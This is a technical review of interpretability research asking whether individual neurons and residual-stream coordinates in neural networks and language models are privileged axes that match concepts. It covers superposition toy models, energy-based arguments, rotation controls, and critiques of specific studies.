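Suppose three equally important features each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The bias is 0, and the features have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature adds 1 to its own reconstruction and subtracts 0.5 from each of the other two.

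| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error | Probability at p = 0.1 | Probability at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.027 |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.243 |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.729 |

The expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. The best guess for the dropped feature is its average, p, which has an expected error of p(1 − p).

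At p = 0.1, the triangle has an expected error of about 0.017, compared with 0.09 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.9, the error from dropping a feature is still 0.09, but the triangle's is about 2.3. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, so overlapping directions are better for features that occur less often than that.

At most one of the three directions can lie on a neuron's axis, because the axes are at right angles and the features are not. Even if one does, each neuron still responds to more than one feature. With the directions given above, neuron 1 equals feature 1 minus half the sum of features 2 and 3, and neuron 2 equals 0.87 times the difference between features 2 and 3. A person might well label neuron 1 after feature 1, the only feature that raises it, but could not give neuron 2 a single name.

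### Shares of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature has:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. In the triangle each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. Features in an opposite pair score 1/2. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few such fractions.

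*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the share of a dimension that a feature gets its capacity, and treats the dimensions as a limited supply to divide among the features. On this account, a feature should get a whole dimension only if giving it the last part of that dimension lowers the loss more than giving that part to another feature would. The toy networks behaved roughly like this when features were unequal. When five features were arranged in a pentagon, making one more frequent pushed the others away from it. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

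A feature with a capacity of 1 has a whole dimension to itself, but that dimension may not correspond to a single neuron. The feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, but it may still combine the activations of every neuron in the layer.

### Adding neurons to the toy model

The networks described so far have no privileged basis, since rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, which acts on the middle layer:

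h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is active | What the best network represents |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | Five features, with one neuron each |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with one neuron each, and three more that share two neurons |
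| 15% | Two features with one neuron each, and five that share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six that share four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features that share all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each represented by a pair of neurons |

Because of the privileged basis, common features were each represented by a single neuron. As features became rarer, each neuron came to represent several, but the arrangement still followed the axes. In the last row, each of the ten features has its own pair of neurons, which uses all ten possible pairs of the five neurons and means each neuron helps represent four features. Such a neuron is polysemantic, but it is not an arbitrary mixture of all ten features.

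Elhage and colleagues point out that the ReLU in this network's middle layer does nothing useful. If the middle layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons above 0, where the ReLU has no effect. They therefore trained another network on a task that requires the ReLU, outputting the absolute value of every feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if features don't share neurons.

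With 100 features and 40 neurons, all neurons were monosemantic when features were active 30% of the time. At 3%, a small number of highly polysemantic neurons represented the less important features, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent nothing else, while many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others.

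If language models behave the same way, a concept that is both common and useful for prediction may have its own neuron, while rarer concepts share neurons. The sentiment neuron fits this well, because its model was trained entirely on product reviews. The prediction is loose because nobody knows how many features a language model represents, how often each is active, or how to assign importance to them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

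Mathematical results on what trained networks learn don't guarantee that single neurons will match concepts. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, draw on theorems showing that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features "up to linear mixing", meaning that the features are present but possibly multiplied by an unknown matrix. Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, so these theorems may apply to language models, but they would support only the claim that features are directions. Klindt and colleagues rely on sparse coding, a separate step after training, to undo the mixing.

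### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to several features even in a layer with at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied such networks, in which every feature could have had a direction perpendicular to the others. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises their work, the random initial weights can by chance draw several features towards the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, can then preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

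Extra neurons make it less likely that two features share a neuron, but they don't rule it out. If each of 1,000 features were assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs would share a neuron.

Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't reveal their cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* counts features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a specified decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Much of the evidence is far from meeting this standard. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons for each class in several datasets, and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is in this group for more than one class. The groups for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. But two random groups of that size would overlap by 30%, and neurons that respond to film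 reviews in general would be in the groups for both classes.

Comparing models could help separate the two causes. If collisions in the starting weights decide which features share a neuron, a model with different starting weights should group them differently. If superposition decides it, two models trained on the same text would tend to combine the same concepts, because in the toy networks the arrangement depended on which features occurred together. Features that always did got perpendicular directions where possible, and features that never did got opposite ones.

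### What mixing costs

The arguments for expecting alignment start from the fact that the nonlinear function treats a mixture worse than it treats separate features. Consider again the layer with one feature for favourable sentiment and one for French text, turned by 45 degrees. Without a nonlinear function, the turned layer loses no information. Now apply ReLU to its two neurons:

| Text | Neurons before ReLU | Neurons after ReLU |
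|---|---|---|
| Neutral, English | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Favourable, English | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 |
| Neutral, French | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Favourable, French | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0 |

No weighted sum of the two neurons now identifies French correctly in all four cases. A favourable English review activates only neuron 1 and should give 0, so neuron 1 would need a weight of 0. But a favourable French review also activates only neuron 1 and should give 1. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the first row requires that constant to be 0. The two features interfere even though their directions are perpendicular. In the aligned layer, ReLU changes nothing, so the problem doesn't arise.

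De Varda and colleagues extend this concern to learning. If two computations share neurons, an update that improves one tends to disturb the other, so it helps to concentrate each computation on a few neurons. But they expect limits to this, because a hidden state of fixed size has to represent many features, and giving each its own axis would reduce flexibility too much. The result would be a compromise between low interference and expressive power. This is plausible, but it is compatible with almost any degree of alignment unless someone measures both the interference and the loss of expressive power. De Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether concentrating information on fewer neurons reduces interference.

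A network can also avoid losing information without separating the features, by adding a large enough constant to both neurons that neither ever falls below 0. ReLU then leaves the mixture intact. The toy networks with biases did this. The neurons are then active even when neither feature is present, which matters if activity is penalized.

### The energy argument

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) analyses two constraints taken from the brain: neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Its first theorem concerns k independent factors, e₁ to e_k, each with mean 0, variance σ² and values between −a and a. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, and it can never be negative. Energy is the average sum of the squared activities. The total variance of the neurons is fixed at C, so energy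 can't be reduced simply by silencing them.

A neuron that equals e₁ can fall to −a, so it needs a constant of a. A neuron that equals 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but it can fall to −1.4a and needs a constant of 1.4a. The constant adds its square to the energy, which is 1.96a² for the mixed neuron and a² for the pure one. For the best choice of constants, the total is

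energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k on neuron j, and the sum covers every neuron and every pair of different factors. The first term is fixed. The second is 0 only if no neuron has weight on more than one factor, so the cheapest code gives each neuron one factor at most.

The proof depends on e₁ and e₂ being independent. If e₁ could never be at its lowest while e₂ was at its highest, the mixed neuron could use a smaller constant.

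Whittington and colleagues' second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and has to predict them. It needs further assumptions, including at least as many neurons as factors. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof, they added the assumption that activity is a linear function of the factors. Their correction shows that the theorem is false without this assumption, by giving a nonlinear code that mixes factors, predicts the data perfectly and uses half the energy of the best linear code. So low energy use and non-negative activity do not always favour representing each factor in separate neurons.

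Their evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. They trained networks with five hidden layers under penalties on activity and weights. When the data were a linear mixture of the factors, every layer separated them. When the data depended nonlinearly on the factors, the early layers mixed them and only the later layers separated them.

Language models only partly meet these assumptions. ReLU activations are never negative, but GELU activations can be slightly negative, and activations in gated MLPs can take either sign. Developers usually penalise large weights during training but not large activations. The features of a text are seldom independent; for example, French place names appear more often in French text. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the theorems don't apply.

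Rare features weaken the argument further. A feature such as French text is either present or absent, unlike a factor that varies between −a and a, so a neuron with positive weights on two such features never goes negative and needs no constant. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, a neuron with weight 0.71 on both uses only about 1% more energy than a neuron with weight 1 on one of them. Mixing still has a drawback, because other neurons must tell the two features apart. But this neuron's extra energy use shrinks as the features become rarer, and superposition is also most useful for rare features.

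### Hard tasks and shared neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that a hard task allows few good solutions, and that two networks that solve it without redundant neurons must therefore develop the same axes.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if that map only pairs up their neurons, possibly with rescaling. The first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they are strongly aligned at the earlier one, for all neurons used in the task. With ReLU, a neuron counts as used if its input is positive for some data and negative for others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight.

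The proof relies on the kink in ReLU, which changes the slope of the layer's output where a neuron's input crosses 0. If the second network's next layer is a linear transformation of the first network's, both must change slope at the same inputs, because the map between them can't add or remove kinks. The second network can produce a kink only where one of its own neurons crosses 0, so every used neuron in the first network must have a partner in the second that crosses 0 on the same inputs.

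Difficulty can be defined as m, the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must have partners. For example, if a layer has 4,096 neurons and reaching that loss requires using at least 1,024 of them, at least a quarter must have partners.

A further theorem shows that weak alignment between two networks at the final layer is enough for strong alignment at every earlier layer. Both networks must be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant neurons. There can be exceptions for some weights, but a random draw has zero probability of producing them.

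Yamins and Nayebi find that strong alignment follows inside the MLP and attention blocks of transformers, but that only weak alignment passes from layer to layer in the residual stream. This agrees with the symmetry argument about which axes are special.

It is uncertain whether language models satisfy the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because performance keeps improving as models get larger, which suggests that larger models use their added capacity. This evidence is indirect, since a larger model usually has more layers as well as wider ones and is trained on more data. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the ratio by pruning neurons or by retraining models with narrower layers. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights, though they see no reason to think it does.

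Two real models also never agree exactly, even at the final layer. The theory has an approximate version, in which a mismatch at one layer can grow by a constant factor at the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors. If each were 2, the squared error could grow by a factor of 4²⁰, about a trillion, over 20 layers, and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless the models agreed almost perfectly at the final layer.

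Even if all the conditions hold, the theorems show only that neurons recur across networks, not that each one represents a single concept. The theory is compatible with superposition. If representing more features than it has neurons improves a model's performance on a task, every neuron is useful and m/d is close to 1. Neurons would then match most closely across models under the same conditions that lead them to represent several features each.

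Theory gives some reason to expect the MLP neurons of a language model to recur in other models and to match common and useful concepts better than chance. It gives little reason to expect a neuron to respond to only one concept, except perhaps for the most common and useful concepts.

### Training networks towards or away from given axes

If certain axes help a network do its task, forcing it to use others should lower its performance. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 180 image networks of two designs to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the same time, they trained each network either to match the axes of a reference network at a particular layer or to differ from them as much as possible.

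The score used to measure the match comes from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which had already found that the axes of independently trained networks agree more than expected by chance. At every layer, the networks trained to match the reference classified photographs more accurately than those trained to differ from it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Each comparison involved 20 networks and gave a p-value below 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

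Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help a network perform its task when nonlinear functions constrain it. The result supports this, but the gap in accuracy could have another cause, because the matching score depends on what the whole layer represents as well as on its individual neurons. Training a network to differ from the reference could remove useful information along with the axes, and training it to match could pass on a good solution that the reference had already found.

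A better control would be to train some networks to match the reference and others to match a randomly rotated copy of it. Both targets would contain the same information, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes.

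## Testing neurons against rotated axes

A search for the neuron that best follows a concept always returns one, even if the match is poor. A rotation control shows how much of that neuron's score comes from the search itself. The researcher rotates the axes at random, repeats the search and compares the scores. Rotation preserves the information in the activations, so if the original neuron axes score higher, the difference must come from the axes.

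### The procedure

De Varda and colleagues adapted their version from earlier work on vision and hearing. It runs as follows.

1. Choose the activations. Run N texts through the model and record one layer, averaging over the tokens of each text. The result is a table X with one row per text and one column per axis.
2. Choose the target. This is a list y of N numbers, for example 1 for each grammatical sentence and 0 for each ungrammatical one. It can also be the activity of a unit in another model or of a spot in the brain.
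3. Split the texts into training, validation and test sets, for example 60%, 20% and 20%.
4. On the training texts, correlate every axis with the target and keep the axis i with the largest absolute correlation.
5. On the test texts, correlate that one axis with the target, reversing the sign if the training correlation was negative. If there are several targets, average their scores.
6. Replace X with XQ, where Q is a random rotation, and repeat steps 4 and 5. Do this for several rotations and average the results.
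7. Fit the rotation Q* that gives the highest score, and score it on the test texts as a ceiling.

De Varda and colleagues also rotate the axes gradually, using a fractional rotation Q^α that leaves them unchanged at α = 0 and applies the full random rotation at α = 1. If the native axes are special, the score should fall as α rises.

If the native score equals the random score, the axes are arbitrary for this target. If it equals the ceiling, no other axes would do better. De Varda and colleagues call anything in between "partially canonical".

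A rotation can point one of its axes in any direction, so with a single target concept, the best rotation puts an axis along the direction in the layer that best follows the concept. The ceiling set by this rotation is therefore about what a linear classifier would reach. If the best single neuron scores below the ceiling, this shows only that some mixture of neurons follows the concept better than any one neuron does.

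The average over rotations suits a claim about a whole layer. For a claim about one neuron, a researcher should compare the neuron's score with that of the best axis in each rotation. If the best axis beats the neuron in 12 of 1,000 rotations, the neuron's score is in roughly the top 1% of the best scores from such searches. De Varda and colleagues drew ten rotations per condition, which is too few to place a neuron in the top 1%.

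### What a search finds by chance

Suppose the activations contain no information about the target. The correlation between an axis and the target over N texts then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The probability that it exceeds some value t in either direction is at most about 2e^(−Nt²/2). With n axes, the expected number that exceed t is at most n times this. Setting that number to 1 gives the level that the best axis will reach:

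t ≈ √(2 ln(2n) / N)

For 4,096 neurons and 1,000 sentences, ln(2n) is 9.01 and t is √(18.02/1,000), or about 0.13. This is an upper bound, and the true average is slightly lower, about 0.12. With only 100 sentences, a researcher would find a neuron that correlates with pure noise at about 0.4.

Testing the chosen axis on held-out texts removes this kind of luck. Their noise is unrelated to the noise in the training texts, so the axis should score about 0 on them.

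Testing on new texts does not remove a second kind of luck, which comes from the geometry of the layer. Suppose the activations of 4,096 neurons vary in only 50 dimensions, equally in each. For a concept that lies within those dimensions, arbitrary axes act like 4,096 random directions in a small space, and the best of them will correlate with the concept at about 0.5. The correlation will hold up on new texts, but any other set of axes would have produced a similar one. If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the best arbitrary axis would reach only about 0.06. A researcher therefore needs to rotate the activations and compare scores to tell whether a neuron's score of 0.4 is unusually high for that layer.

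The control can also mislead when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, as in the residual stream. If 1,279 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 20, a randomly rotated axis contains a little of the large coordinate, which raises the axis's variance from 1 to about 1.31. This multiplies its correlation with any concept uncorrelated with the large coordinate by 1/√1.31, or about 0.87. The ordinary native coordinates contain none of the large one, so their correlations are not reduced. They would beat the rotated axes even if none of them matched a concept better than a random mixture of ordinary coordinates does.

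Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before rotating prevents this. De Varda and colleagues standardise the coordinates, and they describe this step before the rotation. They also leave out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it is punctuation or a special token. The activation vectors at these positions were orders of magnitude longer than elsewhere in most of their models and had inflated the results.

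### Why two early tests on images disagreed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and a network trained on the MNIST digits. They collected the held-out images that most activated a given unit, and those with the highest weighted sum of activations for a random direction.

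The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. On MNIST, for example, the images for one unit showed digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction showed digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole rather than to individual units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Network Dissection*, where rotating the activations left fewer interpretable units. They counted a unit as interpretable if the parts of an image that activated it overlapped enough with the parts that people had labelled as showing some concept.

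The two studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images furthest along each direction and judged whether they had something in common, without using a list of concepts or giving scores. Almost any direction in a trained network passes this test, because the network places similar images close together, so the images furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. They also did not check how the direction responded to all the other images. *Network Dissection* required a unit to match a concept that people had already named, across many images. A random direction can easily favour some mixture of shapes that a viewer can describe afterwards, but it is much less likely to match a named concept such as "dog".

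Counting units above a cut-off can make a difference look larger than it is. If 100 units each score 0.30 and rotation lowers every score to 0.25, the number above a cut-off of 0.28 falls from 100 to 0. Judging by eye can miss a difference, since nobody would notice a change from 0.30 to 0.25 in a row of pictures. The average held-out correlation avoids both problems, so it is a better measure of the size of an effect.

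### MLP neurons in Pythia

In theory, native axes should have the clearest advantage in the MLP activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using the first few layers of Pythia-1B, which has about 8,000 neurons per MLP layer.

The targets were 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The dataset for each compound contained 2,000 short passages that ended in the compound, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that detects "security" regardless of the word before it would fail on this data.

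The researchers picked the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between passages containing the compound and the other passages, and fitted a separate classifier to each neuron. They scored the classifiers on held-out passages by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. They then multiplied the activations by a random matrix and repeated the search on the resulting axes, averaging the results over five such matrices. The 50 best neurons predicted the compounds better than the 50 best random axes did.

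The entries of the matrices were independent draws from a bell curve, so the matrices were not rotations. This hardly matters for single axes, because each column is still a random direction and its length makes no difference to a classifier with one input. In the second comparison, classifiers used several axes at once and again usually did better with neurons. Using these matrices instead of rotations matters somewhat more there, because they stretch some directions and shrink others.

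A different property of the control may have favoured the neurons. A rotated axis sums thousands of activations, so its values tend towards a bell curve, whereas a single neuron stays near zero on most tokens and is occasionally strongly active. A rare compound word is also absent most of the time, so a neuron may fit this pattern regardless of what it represents. A stricter control would rotate the inputs to the nonlinear function and then apply the function, giving random axes the same kind of activity as neurons. Gurnee and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Their passages were easy to tell apart, and context clues may have helped the random axes, so a harder task might have given the neurons a larger lead.

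The neurons that beat the random axes also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences when Gurnee and colleagues ran them on much more text. Three neurons each responded to "social security" among many other things, but their sum separated it almost perfectly from the other word pairs. These neurons are polysemantic and still fit a nameable feature better than random axes do, as one would expect from the toy models of superposition.

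Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to respond to a single property of a whole passage, such as being in French, being Go code or coming from a US patent. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use that word. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

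These are better examples of neurons that match concepts than the compound-word neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues reported the random-basis test only for compound words. For other features, they used a baseline of random directions that had not gone through a search. This baseline is too weak because much of a selected neuron's lead over unselected directions could come from the selection itself. In their results, averaged over models and features, a randomly chosen neuron had an F1 of 0.573, while the neuron with the largest difference between classes had 0.832.

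*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compares MLP neurons with other native axes instead of random ones. It measures how well different sets of directions in GPT-2 medium identify 12 properties of tokens, including plural nouns, past-tense verbs, repeated tokens and direct objects. The MLP neurons did best. This agrees with the argument about nonlinear functions, but it is weaker evidence than a rotation control would provide. An MLP layer in this model has four times as many axes as the residual stream, and searching more axes raises the best score. The layers may also differ in what information they hold.

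### Separate training runs

Brown, Vyas and Bansal examined whether networks have special axes and whether separate training runs arrive at the same ones in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023). They found that the later parts of a network cannot undo an arbitrary rotation of its activations, whereas those of a linear network could. When they compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, even wide image networks did not arrive at a common set of axes.

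The axes of two networks agreed much more when Brown and colleagues froze a few early layers in the same state in both. This suggests that a layer's axes depend partly on the axes that feed into it, so early accidents of training could spread through the network. If so, a concept may have its own neuron in one training run and not in the next, for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Brown and colleagues also studied whether averaging the weights of two networks causes a large rise in loss. Wider networks were easier to average, but their axes were not more similar to each other, so successful averaging is weak evidence that the neurons of two networks correspond.

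The result concerns a single shared basis, which is a demanding standard. Two networks could lack one and still have axes that match more closely than randomly rotated axes would.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested for this weaker agreement in 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They measured the residual stream after each block, where the architecture gives no reason to expect special axes.

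They used three kinds of target. The first was the residual stream of another model. Using 627 sentences, they compared Pythia-160M with each of the other models, including a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed.

The second was the brain activity of nine people who had read the same sentences in a scanner, 384 in one experiment and 243 in another. In the brain regions that respond to language, the researchers kept the 20% of voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) with the most repeatable responses. They held out whole passages for testing because neighbouring sentences came from the same passages.

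The third consisted of named linguistic features. A "Wug" test contrasts correct and incorrect endings on invented words. BLiMP contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the researchers took one task from each of its 12 areas of grammar. A category test contrasts phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The last two targets were people's ratings of 13,372 words, one for how strongly each word relates to six senses and the other for three aspects of emotion.

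| Target | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score |
|---|---|---|
| Units of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

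The native axes did better than the rotated axes on all eight targets. The researchers also checked each target at four depths in the models, and the average difference favored the native axes in all 32 cases and was statistically significant in 28.

### How large the advantage is

Between models, the average score was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 on randomly rotated ones, so matches on rotated axes scored more than 90% as high. Squaring these scores shows that the matches explain about 7% and 6% of the variance in a typical target unit. The two copies of Pythia-160M scored slightly higher overall, with 0.30 on native axes, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for other pairs.

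With 376 training sentences and the 768 coordinates of Pythia-160M, the chance formula gives 0.20 for pure noise. That is ten times the difference the researchers were trying to detect, so they needed to hold out sentences for testing.

The consistency across models is good evidence that the difference is real. The researchers report p = 0.0005 for 12 out of 12, the smallest value their test can give with 12 models. But there are fewer than 12 independent confirmations, because four of the models are versions of GPT-2, three are versions of Mamba, and every comparison between models involves the same Pythia model.

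The brain scores are much lower, at 0.065 on native axes and 0.054 on random ones in the first experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in the second. Brain scans are noisy, and even the selected voxels correlated with themselves across two sessions at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average, so no model could have scored very high. Rotation lowered the brain scores by about 17% and 27%, a larger relative drop than between models. The second experiment's result is less secure because it became marginal when the researchers matched on signed instead of absolute correlations. They attribute this to an artefact in the later layers of the largest GPT-2.

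An average can also hide how the gains are distributed across units. A lead of 0.021 could mean that every target unit matches a native axis slightly better than a rotated one, or that 5% of the units gain 0.42 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, a few coordinates would be real matches and most would be arbitrary, which is close to what people find when they look for nameable neurons by hand. Someone judging a particular neuron would need the scores of individual axes.

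The fitted rotations did much better than the native axes on the linguistic features. They scored between 0.59 and 0.78, while the native axes scored at most 0.054 higher than random ones. The native axes came closer to the fitted ones on brain activity. Across all language voxels, random, native and fitted axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native axes' gain over random axes was about a third of the fitted axes' gain.

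De Varda and colleagues worried that the ceiling for features might be unfair, because they had fitted a separate rotation for each task. They therefore fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks together, and it did equally well, scoring 0.782 on grammar compared with 0.778 for the separate fits. This answers their worry, but it was to be expected, because the tasks contain only 23 target variables and a residual stream with hundreds of coordinates has room to give each one an axis. The result doesn't show that a rotation could align every feature in a model with its own axis, which would be impossible if there are more features than coordinates.

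### Sparse readouts and growth in training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of all the coordinates to each linguistic feature and used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the weights were on a few coordinates. In every model, the weights were more concentrated when the coordinates were the native axes than when they were rotated ones. The fits used an L2 penalty, which doesn't favor concentrated weights the way an L1 penalty does, so the concentration reflects the activations.

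The experiment supports the claim that a classifier the researchers fitted reads each feature from a small subset of units. The researchers describe this as the model itself reading the features that way, but the model's next block may use the same information with quite different weights.

To find out when the advantage appears, they tested five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 29 points in training. At each point they compared two models of the same size trained from different seeds. Before training, the advantage of native axes over random ones averaged 0.003, not distinguishable from zero. At the end of training it was 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps, or around 60 billion tokens.

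The native axes' advantage therefore comes mostly from training, which is consistent with the symmetry argument for the residual stream. The advantage also did not rise and fall with the overall agreement between models. At every model size except the smallest, the native and random scores both peaked within the first 2,000 steps, dropped and then partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened.

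Adam is one possible cause. De Varda and colleagues also suggest how concepts in particular could reach the coordinates. If a coordinate of the residual stream receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may take on their pattern of responses, and theory gives reasons to expect MLP neurons to recur across models. They have not tested this, but one could check whether the coordinates with the largest advantage also depend on the fewest MLP neurons.

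### Vision, hearing and the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used the same method to find special axes outside language. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, they report that these axes agree between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that the axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and help a system generalise under biologically realistic constraints.

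According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in this work on vision and hearing come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. They suggest that language may require the same hidden state to serve many purposes, from grammar to reasoning, which would favour mixtures. This is possible, but the units being compared also differ. Convolutional networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each unit, while no such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. A comparison with the MLP activations of language models would be fairer, and the gap might be smaller there. The two studies are also not independent, since Khosla is a senior author of the work on language models.

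### Reading concepts from the signs of coordinates

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a much stronger claim for native axes. They argue that one can detect concepts from the coordinates of the residual stream without first learning a rotation or a set of directions. Their method, called Bag of Dims, keeps only the sign of each coordinate.

For a concept such as animals, they take 50 example tokens and score each coordinate by

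(1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of example tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and q is the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means that the sign reveals nothing, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly. All coordinates that score at least 0.75 form the feature, and a new token matches the feature to the extent that its signs agree with the expected ones.

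In four language models, this method detected nearly all of 175 concepts with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a random token with the concept scores higher than a random token without it. With signs alone and all magnitudes set to 1, the models also kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy at placing the next token among their top five predictions.

Nalagatla and colleagues ran controls in which they replaced the example tokens with random sets of tokens, shuffled the signs among the coordinates, and repeated the search on untrained models. They also reversed the signs in a running model, which made words for the concept less likely, while reversing the signs of random coordinates or those of an unrelated feature had no effect. None of these controls rotates the axes. The comparison with random token sets shows that the concepts are real groups, and the comparison with untrained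 models shows that training produced the structure. Both results would hold even if training had arranged the concepts along directions unrelated to the coordinates.

The method would probably work on rotated axes too. If the angle between two vectors is θ, a random axis gives them different signs with probability θ/π. With 2,560 random axes, the width of one of the models, the share of axes on which the signs differ estimates the angle to within about 2 degrees. Tokens with similar activation vectors would therefore have similar signs on almost any set of axes.

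The result for next-token accuracy has a similar explanation. Rotating an activation vector at random, keeping only the signs, and rotating back produces a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is close to √(2/π), or 0.80, whatever the original was. On native axes, the similarity is also 0.80 if the coordinates follow a bell curve, and lower if a few are outliers. By this measure, random axes should preserve the activations at least as well as native axes do. Shuffling the signs reduced accuracy to zero, but assigning signs to the wrong coordinates would ruin the vector on any axes.

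Nalagatla and colleagues also found that a classifier that combined coordinates nonlinearly did no better than a weighted sum. They take this as evidence for reading coordinates one at a time. But a weighted sum can represent a direction at any angle to the axes, so its success isn't evidence for or against the axes being special.

Even if the native axes did have an advantage, the features would not be single neurons. They are closer to directions, because detecting or removing one typically takes many coordinates. In the feature collections that Nalagatla and colleagues built without labels, the median feature used 18 to 181 coordinates, depending on the model and where they read the signs. When they reversed signs in a running model, they had to change some 200 to 500 coordinates to have an effect.

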